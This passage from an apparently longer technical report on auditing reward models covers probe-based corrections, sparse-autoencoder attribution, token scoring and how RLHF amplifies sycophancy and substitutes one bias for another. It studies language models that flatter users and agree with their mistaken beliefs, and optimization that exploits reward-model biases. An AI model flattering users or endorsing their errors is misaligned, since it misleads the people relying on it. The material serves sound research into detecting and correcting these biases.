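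This calculation assumes that agreement adds the same amount to an answer's score whether or not the user is right. To check this, researchers can score the answers when the user has given no opinion, so that the correct answer's lead is just c. Comparing this lead with the other two leads gives separate values for agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right one, as long as stating an opinion doesn't affect the scores in any other way.

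If a question has several wrong answers, researchers can also compare a wrong answer that the user suggested with one that nobody suggested. This works even if the user is always wrong, but it can't show how much agreement adds to a correct answer. Like agreement, praise for the user's claim is hard to separate from correctness, because "What a great insight!" implies that the claim is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by complimenting the question instead.

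Fein and colleagues first used the reward model to score the answers to multiple-choice questions, to see whether it ranked the correct one highest. They then added "I think the answer is…" to the user's message, followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer.

When the user suggested an incorrect answer to a question that a model had originally got right, Skywork's Qwen 8B model favored the suggested answer 24% of the time, its Llama model 31%, Qwen 0.6B 43%, the AllenAI model 58% and the OpenAssistant model 63%. When the user suggested the correct answer, the four newer models favored it 84% to nearly 100% of the time. The OpenAssistant model did so only 60% of the time, even though it had ranked that answer first before the user endorsed it. Any added sentence may disturb this model's scores, so its 63% may not be entirely due to agreement with the user.

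When the models had originally got a question wrong, they followed a correct suggestion between 39% and 82% of the time, averaged equally over the four datasets. The AllenAI model had the highest rate, but it also followed incorrect suggestions about half the time.

Most of the models followed correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones, but this doesn't prove that they distinguished between the two. Suppose agreeing with the user always adds one point to an answer's score. The model then switches to the user's answer whenever that answer was originally less than one point behind. If the correct answers it had ranked too low were mostly close behind, it would accept many good corrections even though the added point didn't depend on correctness.

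### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases inside the reward models. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. For hedging, the researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers to the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length one to get a direction p, which they call a linear probe. They then removed this direction from the list for every response:

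h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The dot product p·h measures how far the response lies along the hedging direction. If the final layer computes the score as r = w·h + b, where w and b are fixed, the new score is

r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p).

The correction therefore subtracts an amount proportional to the model's internal measure of hedging. This resembles residualization but uses a feature from inside the model instead of a count of words or comments. The correction does not require retraining the reward model.

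Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, turning drops of 9 to 31 percentage points into differences between −3.6 and +1.8. Removing the length direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy with verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and raised the accuracy of Skywork's Qwen 8B model from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork's Llama model gained only two points. The OpenAssistant model had been choosing correct solutions because they were long, and its accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy with concise ones.

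Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Their length bias seems to have mattered little when the candidates were ordinary solutions instead of deliberately padded ones.

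After the hedging correction, the models generally preferred direct correct answers on questions they had got right and hedged ones on questions they had got wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that the preference now depends on the model's own uncertainty. Selection could produce some of this pattern, because a model gets a question right when the direct correct answer scores unusually high, and an answer picked for its high score will tend to beat a reworded version of itself.

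The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, it would favor high confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the favored label and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

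The method was much less successful for agreement. The researchers built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion and removed it in the same way. The table shows averages over the four datasets, each counted equally.

| Reward model | Originally right, switches to the user's wrong answer: before → after | Originally wrong, switches to the user's correct answer: before → after |
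|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 26% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |

In every model, the correction reduced good switches more than bad ones. The AllenAI model lost most of its ability to benefit from correct suggestions and still followed wrong ones half the time. Its rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36% on MMLU but rose from 76% to 89% on the mathematics questions.

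A single agreement direction is a poor target because agreeing with a user who is right looks similar inside the model to agreeing with one who is wrong. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same internal numbers to separate the two kinds of agreement. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers that separated hedged from direct answers scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and removing one direction reduced their scores to between 0.52 and 0.56. For length, removal reduced the scores from at least 0.84 to between 0.51 and 0.77.

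The classifier results for agreement and hedging aren't directly comparable because the hedging classifier separated hedged responses from unhedged ones, while the agreement classifier separated good agreement from bad. The agreement classifier's low scores suggest that a correction based on agreement alone can't reliably spare the cases in which the user is right. They don't show that agreement itself is hard to detect.

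Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models favored some positions in a list of options inside the question. Removing position directions reduced this preference in several of the models. Scores also varied with how much a response resembled the writing of a particular language model, measured by how predictable the response was to that model compared with nine others. They argue that removing a single direction can't correct this, because style is too entangled with content. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Such text may be better in other ways, so this isn't clear evidence of bias, but it is a reason for a conjoint study to use responses written by more than one language model.

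## Audits that attribute the reward to internal features

Fein and colleagues had decided to look for hedging before they removed the hedging direction from their reward models. An attribution audit instead starts from the score and divides it among the model's internal features. It works on ordinary responses, without rewriting them, and can reveal attributes that nobody thought to test. But a feature's share of a score can be very different from the effect of changing the matching attribute in the text.

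### Splitting a score among features

As in those corrections, the final layer, or reward head, turns the model's internal list of numbers for a response, h, into the score

r = w·h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights. A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant, we can write

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

Each d is a direction, which is the same for every response. Each f is an activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present in this response and is usually zero. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the autoencoder misses. Substituting this into the first equation gives

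r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + b.

A feature's contribution to the reward is its activation times w·d, the alignment of its direction d with the reward weights w. Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens* that we can calculate these alignments from the weights alone, before scoring any text. *IR³* (2026) presents the same breakdown of contributions as a "reward scorecard" for each response.

In an invented example, h has two numbers, w is (2, 1), b is zero and the dictionary has three features. The reward model scores two responses, A and B.

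| Feature | Direction | Alignment | Activation in A | Contribution in A | Activation in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Hedging | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | +0.2 | | −0.3 |
| Score | | | | 3.1 | | 2.9 |

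A scores 0.2 points higher than B overall, but on the three features alone, B leads by 3.2 to 2.9. The reconstruction errors reverse the ranking, so an audit that reported only the named features would pick the wrong winner.

A feature's direct effect on the score depends on its alignment with w as well as its activation. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks a reward model's features by how much their activations differ between chosen and rejected responses. In the example, flattery has the largest activation difference (0.8), but it contributes 0.8 points to the score gap, while step-by-step explanation contributes 1.0. A feature whose direction has zero alignment with w has no direct effect on the score, even if it perfectly separates chosen from rejected responses.

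Reconstruction errors can be large. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) applied autoencoders trained on an ordinary Llama language model to reward models built from it. Replacing the internal state in one of the first ten layers with its reconstruction changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The reconstructions were much worse in later layers, probably because reward training had changed those layers most.

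That is a problem because the formula applies only to the last layer, which the head reads. A feature in an early layer affects the score through all the layers above it, and those layers are nonlinear. Many reward models also rescale h just before the head by an amount that depends on all of its entries, so changing one feature slightly changes the contributions of the others.

### A reward model that scores features directly

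One way to avoid the reconstruction error is to build the reward model around the autoencoder, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 language model and discards the rest. An autoencoder turns the internal state at the last token into features, and the head reads the activations:

r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

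Each feature has its own learned weight, and the features' contributions add up exactly to the score. The largest version has a dictionary of 65,536 features. Up to 192 of them can be active in one response, so a complete explanation of a score may have that many terms.

SARM doesn't seem to lose accuracy by working this way. Its largest version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model about twice its size. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

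GPT-4o labeled each feature by reading passages that activated it and describing what they had in common. It labeled one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations". Two of the three printed passages fit that label because they concern privacy and respect, but the third is a standard closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The feature might respond partly to polite endings, in which case the label overstates how much the reward model favors ethical content. Similarly, the passages for a feature with a negative weight, labeled "derogatory and offensive", include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

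To test whether the features control the score, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses on one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On another benchmark, the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. The weight only affects responses in which the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature is active mostly where it should be. The test doesn't show which words activate the feature, or how the score would change if someone edited a response to be safer.

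### Features that track something simpler

A feature that seems to indicate good reasoning can respond mostly to something else. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied the activity of a language model, not a reward model, while it processed solutions that had earned high or low rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained an autoencoder on 1,000 solutions of each kind and looked for features that separated the two groups.

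The groups overlapped almost completely when compared on all 16,384 features, with a silhouette score of 0.005 (scores are near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones). The score was 0.79 when only the features that individually distinguished the groups were used. One of these features responded to mathematical symbols and another to words such as "formula" and "remember", but this may not mean that the autoencoder had found the components of good reasoning.

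Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete.

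The 0.79 is also inflated, because the researchers chose features for how well they separated the solutions, then measured the separation on those same solutions. An autoencoder trained on general text, without the reward-sorted solutions, produced no features that separated the groups.

But completeness may not be the whole explanation. A classifier given the full text was right 84% of the time, and removing the words and formatting that mark a final answer only lowered its accuracy to 83%. The 70% figure also varied widely between test splits. The study does establish that a feature's association with high reward has the same weakness as a regression on existing responses.

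### Contributions and causes

Nadaf's software can split a score among autoencoder features, but *reward-lens* lists that experiment as future work and reports a simpler split among the model's components. Each layer of a reward model has two components, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the running total that becomes h, so the score from a 32-layer model is the sum of 64 contributions, plus small terms for the input and the constant.

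Nadaf calculated how much internal components contributed to the reward in two reward models, Skywork's Llama 8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. The last MLP's contribution was almost always among the ten largest.

Nadaf then used activation patching to test whether components with large contributions also had large effects on the score. This method runs the model on the better response, replaces one component's activity with its activity from the worse response, and measures how the score changes. In one pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

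These averages come from only three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little. But we should expect some disagreement because of how the measures are defined. A component's contribution is only what it adds directly to the final total. Every later layer builds on the first MLP's output, so patching that MLP disrupts almost everything, even if it adds little to the total directly.

*reward-lens* also compares the effects of changing the text with the effects of changing the model's internal state. For the text test, Nadaf scored a few pairs of responses that differed in an attribute. For the internal test, Nadaf found the direction inside the model that separated contrasting texts and added it to the internal state. The table shows the results for the Skywork model, with text effects in standard deviations of the score difference and internal effects in reward points per unit added.

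| Attribute in the text | Effect in the text | Matching internal direction | Effect inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 (3 pairs) | Verbosity | +0.91 |
| Confidence | −2.08 (2 pairs) | Confidence | +0.77 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 (2 pairs) | Agreement | +1.00 |

All three signs are reversed between the text results and the internal results. With two or three pairs per attribute, the text results could easily be wrong. The internal results are also questionable, because the hedging direction raised the score too, by 0.71, even though hedging is close to the opposite of confidence. Perhaps all the directions include something the contrasting texts had in common, such as better writing.

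The internal effects also add little information beyond the alignments. For all six directions that Nadaf tested, the effect was 2.8 to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the reward weights. We would expect such a steady ratio if the directions were added near the end of the network, where the score is almost a linear function of the internal state. In that case, the test confirms how the reward head calculates the score but doesn't show that a more agreeable response would score higher.

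### Why a contribution can differ from a text effect

Editing a response usually changes several features at once. If the edit changes each activation from f to f′, the score changes by

(f₁′ − f₁)(w·d₁) + (f₂′ − f₂)(w·d₂) + …,

plus the change in the reconstruction error. An experiment on the text measures this whole sum, while an attribution audit reports each term separately.

Suppose a reward model scores a plain response to a question, and then two edited versions. One presents the explanation as numbered steps, and the other opens with a hedge. These invented numbers are the contributions of four features, with no reconstruction error:

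| Feature | Original | With numbered steps | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Connected prose | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Direct answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Hedging | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Score | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

In the version with numbered steps, the numbered-steps feature makes the largest contribution, 2.0 points. But adding the steps raises the score by only 0.1, because the response loses almost as much for no longer being connected prose. The hedging feature contributes only −0.1, but adding the hedge lowers the score by 1.2, mostly by weakening the feature for a direct answer. Both measurements are correct, but someone reading the contributions would conclude that numbered steps matter much more to the score than hedging, while someone comparing scores before and after each edit would conclude the opposite.

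*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result from an informal study of a seven-billion-parameter preference model. Its author trained autoencoders on six layers of the model, found features whose removal changed the reward, and then edited short answers by hand to see whether the matching text had the same effect. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably, and so did saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong. Removing the responsible features lowered the reward again, but usually not all the way. Fake web addresses lowered the reward, and removing the five most relevant features did not return it to its original level. The text edits therefore had effects that the identified features didn't account for.

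Conversely, removing features for film titles and famous names affected the reward, but the author couldn't find a text edit that used them. These features may have belonged to a broader group for items in a list, which would make their labels too narrow.

### Scoring every possible word

Another way to find unsuspected preferences is to score every possible response, which is feasible if responses are one token long. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

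Two models from the same developer ranked words noticeably differently. One ranked "love" highest, and its lowest-ranked words were mainly slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" highest, and its lowest-ranked entries included many fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, probably because such words are common in the rejected responses of safety training data. A researcher choosing attributes in advance might well not have tested for this.

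The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the scores did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including noncommittal answers such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative a word is, this tendency was statistically clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

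The researchers scored the whole vocabulary, so the ranking for a given question has no sampling error. The results still depend on which questions they asked, and one-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models usually score. A single token also can't show how the score changes when a correct answer includes a hedge or an extra paragraph. Scoring every possible answer can't go much further, because the Llama 3 vocabulary allows over 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used a search algorithm that looks for high- and low-scoring sequences without trying them all.

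### Explaining one comparison at a time

An audit can also examine why a reward model preferred one response to another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for this, which used a fixed list of 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and assertiveness. For each attribute, GPT-4o found the relevant words in the preferred response and changed them to make the response worse. It also changed the other response to make it better. The paper calls an edit that reversed the reward model's preference a counterfactual and one that didn't a semifactual.

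The share of comparisons that an edit reverses roughly measures how sensitive the model is to the edited attribute. Jiang and colleagues tested three small OpenAssistant models, only one of which had been trained on a particular set of comparisons about harmlessness. On those comparisons, making the preferred response more harmful reversed that model's choices especially often, as it should. The edits also exposed some odd preferences, such as when a user asked about betting on dog fights and the model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o had made it disrespectful or added false information.

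The reversal rate depends on how close the two scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers a response's score by 0.5 points reverses the preference if the response led by 0.3, but not if it led by 0.7. Pairs with close scores would therefore make a reward model look more sensitive to every attribute. Jiang and colleagues also compared edited responses with originals, so their results include any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting.

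*RewardExplainer* replaces the fixed list with a language model that proposes its own explanations, and trains that model with the add-and-remove test described earlier. The model first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, then generates several for each pair of responses. An explanation passes if adding the behavior it describes raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the model more likely to produce explanations like those that passed.

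For the reward model FsfairX, 48.44% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 35.57% of GPT-4o's. With imitation training alone, 32.33% passed, so the improvement came from the feedback. The improvement was smaller for the two other reward models. With RM-Mistral-7B, it was 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points in three training runs, and the 95% intervals all excluded zero.

The training rewards explanations for passing the same kind of test later used to evaluate them. Some of the gain may therefore come from proposing behaviors that are easy to add and remove, such as bullet points, instead of finding the main reason for a preference.

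The tests also don't account for the size of each effect. In one printed example, the proposed behavior is asking the user which kind of wave they mean. Adding this question to one response raised its score by 2.47 points, while removing a similar request from another lowered its score by only 0.31, yet both count as successes. The first edit also replaced an irrelevant question about water on the moon, which may account for much of the gain.

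Some explanations are still informative. For the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, one response gave v = 24 after several steps and another gave v = 4 with no working. Both are wrong, since v is −1, but RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 2.4 points higher. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6.

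### How the audits compare with conjoint analysis

| | Attribution to internal features | Explanations of single comparisons | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What adds up to this score? | Which edits change this preference? | How much does an attribute change scores on average? |
| Access needed | The model's weights and internal activity | Scores | Scores or choices |
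| Unsuspected attributes | Can find them, but they need names | Can find them if there is no fixed list | Can't find them |
| Interactions | Hidden in the activations | Not estimated | Estimated directly |
| Uncertainty | Mostly about what features mean | Intervals for success rates | Standard errors clustered by prompt |
| Main cost | Training an autoencoder | Several rewrites per comparison | Writing and checking every version |

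If a developer lets outsiders score responses but doesn't release the model, outsiders can run a conjoint study, which needs only the scores, but they can't attribute the reward to internal features.

Interactions are easy to miss in an attribution audit because the features' contributions always sum to the reward. In Weon and Kang's code experiment, comments removed about 45% of one model's reward for correct code. If that model had a feature for bugs, the feature's alignment with the reward weights would be the same in every program, and the interaction could show up as a weaker activation in commented code. To notice this, a researcher would have to compare the feature's activation in correct and buggy code, each with and without comments, which is itself a factorial experiment.

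Single edits can mislead in a similar way. In one example from *RewardExplainer*, a user asked whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The response that said four scored 6.7 points lower than the one that explained it has none. Three edits, each made separately, raised the lower score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These gains total 12.8 points, almost twice the gap, so they must overlap, perhaps because more than one of the edits also corrected the mistake. Measuring the overlap would require an experiment that combined the edits.

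Feature attribution and conjoint analysis have different sources of uncertainty. A feature's contribution to one score has no sampling error, but it depends on how the autoencoder divides the model's activity into features, and another autoencoder might divide it differently. The informal study found four features related to thanking someone, including one for the punctuation after "thank you". If an attribute worth 2 points is split evenly over four features, each contributes 0.5, and all four could rank below the single feature of a less important attribute. In a conjoint study, the researcher defines the attribute in advance, and the standard error measures how much its estimated effect would vary with a new sample of prompts.

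Nadaf reports that on one high-end graphics processor, calculating the contributions for a pair takes about ten seconds, patching all 64 components takes half an hour, and training an autoencoder for one layer takes 8 to 24 hours. Once trained, the autoencoder can be used on any number of responses. A conjoint study needs far less computing, and the main work is writing the responses.

### Using attribution to choose what to test

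Attribution is more useful than conjoint analysis when nobody knows what a reward model is responding to, or when a developer wants to edit the model and needs to know where. Conjoint analysis is better for predicting how a change in wording will change the score. That prediction usually matters more for training, because the language model can affect the reward model's features only through the text it writes.

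An audit of internal features can suggest attributes to test in a conjoint experiment. A researcher could first run the autoencoder on ordinary pairs of responses and list the features that account for most of the score gaps. The researcher would then read passages in which each feature is active and turn its label into instructions a writer can follow. "Ethical considerations", for example, might become two attributes, a privacy warning and a polite closing line. A factorial experiment on new prompts would vary these attributes along with correctness and estimate the effect of each.

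The new prompts matter because a feature chosen for its large contribution on one set of responses will tend to look less important on another. The analysis must also correct for the number of attributes tested. If 20 attributes have no effect, about one will still appear significant at the 5% level.

After the experiment, running the autoencoder on both versions of a response also shows which features the edit changed, including any it wasn't meant to change. In the comments on the informal study, a reader asked whether autoencoders were any better than looking at high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common, and testing the guess by editing. The author replied that a person who shortens a response may also remove the final punctuation without noticing, and that the features would show this. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that autoencoders produce better guesses,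 and the study didn't compare them with the simpler method.

Some researchers rewrite responses first, then use the rewrites to find internal features. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown formatting and remove the formatting from a copy of each. They then identified the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) similarly uses autoencoder features to detect preferences that change when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning.

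No published study seems to have compared conjoint estimates with an internal attribution on the same reward model. Nadaf's study and the informal study each changed both texts and internal features in one model, but with only a handful of texts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *BiasReducer*, which covers five reward models. They trained an autoencoder with one feature reserved for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The length feature had to follow differences in word count between ordinary responses and move in the right direction when a language model lengthened or shortened a response. A separate term absorbed changes common to all the rewrites, a problem that Reber and colleagues address by rewriting twice.

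For each attribute, Liu and colleagues then reduced the reward head's dependence on the matching direction. Combining several of these corrections raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of human votes chosen because style and preference conflict, the average gain was 18 points. Any correction that weakens the reward for style tends to raise accuracy on such pairs, so we can't tell from the gains whether each correction was the right size. A factorial experiment before and after correction would show how much the effect of length fell and whether the effects of confidence or correctness also changed.

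## Whether measured preferences predict what training produces

Even if a reward model favors compliments on average, training on its scores can make a language model less flattering. In the invented formula from the worked design, a compliment adds 0.2 points on average, but the highest of the sixteen scores, 2.4, belongs to a response that is correct, long, unhedged and free of compliments. If the language model can answer the question, a developer who samples enough responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will get no flattery. If the language model always answers wrongly, the highest available score is 1.2, for a long answer with both a hedge and a compliment, so the selected response will always contain flattery.

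The average effect weights all sixteen versions equally, while optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the language model can produce. Some of these may combine attributes in ways the audit didn't cover. A study that compared responses with one compliment to responses with none also doesn't measure how the reward model scores a response with five.

### From an attribute effect to a trained model

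Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the reward changes a language model's behavior. They start from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference copy π₀. The best possible solution gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This solution only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. Let p be the share of those responses that have some attribute. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the attribute, and M₀ the average among the rest. After training, the share is

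p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀),

which is higher than p exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

In the simplest case, the attribute adds the same number of points, a, to any response's score and is unrelated to everything else in the reference model's responses. M₁/M₀ then equals exp(a/β), and training multiplies the odds of the attribute by that factor. If a compliment adds 0.3 points and β is 0.1, the odds rise about twentyfold. A language model that flattered users 10% of the time before training would do so 69% of the time afterward, and one that started at 1% would reach 17%. The part-worth from a conjoint study, p and β would be enough to forecast the change.

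Attributes are often correlated in a language model's responses. Suppose correctness adds one point to the reward and a compliment adds nothing. Half the responses contain a compliment, and 80% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the others. With β at 1, training raises the share of responses with a compliment from 50% to 56%, and as β approaches zero, the share approaches 62%. A well-designed conjoint study would correctly find that compliments have no effect on the reward, yet the trained model would use more of them. A forecast therefore has to include the correlations between attributes, which the conjoint experiment is designed to remove.

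### Means and upper tails

When training is weak (β is large), the change in the attribute's share is approximately

p(1 − p) · (difference in mean reward) / β.

With weak optimization, the direction of the change depends only on the difference in mean scores. As optimization gets stronger, the highest scores matter more, and Shapira and colleagues give a simple case in which they reverse the result. In a version with specific numbers, a user has stated a mistaken belief, and half of the language model's responses agree with it. Every agreeing response scores 1. Of the responses that correct the user, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, perhaps because they explain the mistake unusually well. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 compared with 0.3, but strong enough optimization favors the corrections that score 3.

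Best-of-N sampling picks an agreeing response if none of the N samples scores 3 and at least one scores 1. Since 5% of responses score 3 and 45% score 0, this happens with probability 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ.

| Number of samples, N | Selected response agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

Someone who tested with four samples would conclude that the reward model makes sycophancy worse, while someone who tested with 64 would conclude that it almost eliminates it. Reinforcement learning gives a similar reversal, with the share of agreeing responses at 55% when β is 2, 48% when β is 1, and 15% when β is 0.5. The opposite could also happen, with sycophancy becoming dominant because a few sycophantic responses scored very high, even though corrections scored better on average.

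Win rates can also mislead. Responses that agree with the user could win most comparisons and still have a lower mean score than responses that disagree. Weak training would then make the model agree less often.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. This penalty is β · log(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is no greater than M₀. In the example, it is 0.40 points when β is 2 and zero when β is 1. Subtracting the whole mean difference of 0.7 would be too much in both cases. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

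### Reward gaps on prompts with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The mean reward gap is the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the corrective ones.

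The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. An average over all prompts could therefore show a preference for correction even though the reward favors the user's mistake on a large share of them.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The gaps came from another model's responses, so they did predict this result, but the test was limited because the same reward model scored the same prompts in both stages.

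The evidence on training is weaker. A public version of the same language model that had gone through reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the version without it. Shapira and colleagues report this only for all prompts together, so we can't tell whether agreement rose on positive-gap prompts and fell on the others. The overall rise is a little surprising because most prompts had a negative gap. The positive gaps may have been larger, or behavior learned on some prompts may have spread to others. The reward used to train the public model may also have differed from the rewards in the study.

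Some of the gaps are uncertain. With 64 responses of each kind, a gap smaller than about a third of the standard deviation of the scores could easily be due to chance. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The difference in style matters little for a forecast if the trained model's agreeing responses have the same style as the ones measured, but a model ordered never to correct the user may write differently from one given no such instruction.

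### Correcting one attribute can change another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when developers try to remove an unwanted preference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores came from a recent Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens in the response, and did four 600-step runs at each penalty.

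| Result after training | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU nor a measure of sycophancy showed a statistically clear change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and judged the correction successful.

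Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because optimization that can no longer increase reward through length does so through confidence instead. The length penalty may also have favored confidence more directly, since at 8 points per hundred tokens, removing an eight-token hedge gains 0.64 points regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. Shorter responses may also leave out reasoning that helps the model find the right answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but in all of them a correction aimed at length affects other attributes.

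Estimating the attributes jointly can reveal this risk. In the worked design, a six-word hedge gained 0.14 points through its length alone. Suppose the reward model also subtracts 0.10 points for expressing uncertainty. Adding a hedge then raises the score by 0.04 points overall, so training slightly favors it. If the developer then removes the reward for length, the same hedge lowers the score by 0.10 points. Researchers who measured only length would not predict the loss of hedging, while a joint analysis would show them the 0.10-point penalty for uncertainty. However, that penalty is the same before and after the correction, so comparing the two values would suggest that hedging was unaffected. The researcher has to add up the effects of everything that changes when the language model writes a hedge, including the extra words.

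Length and agreement may be linked in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although the GRPO experiment found no clear increase in sycophancy.

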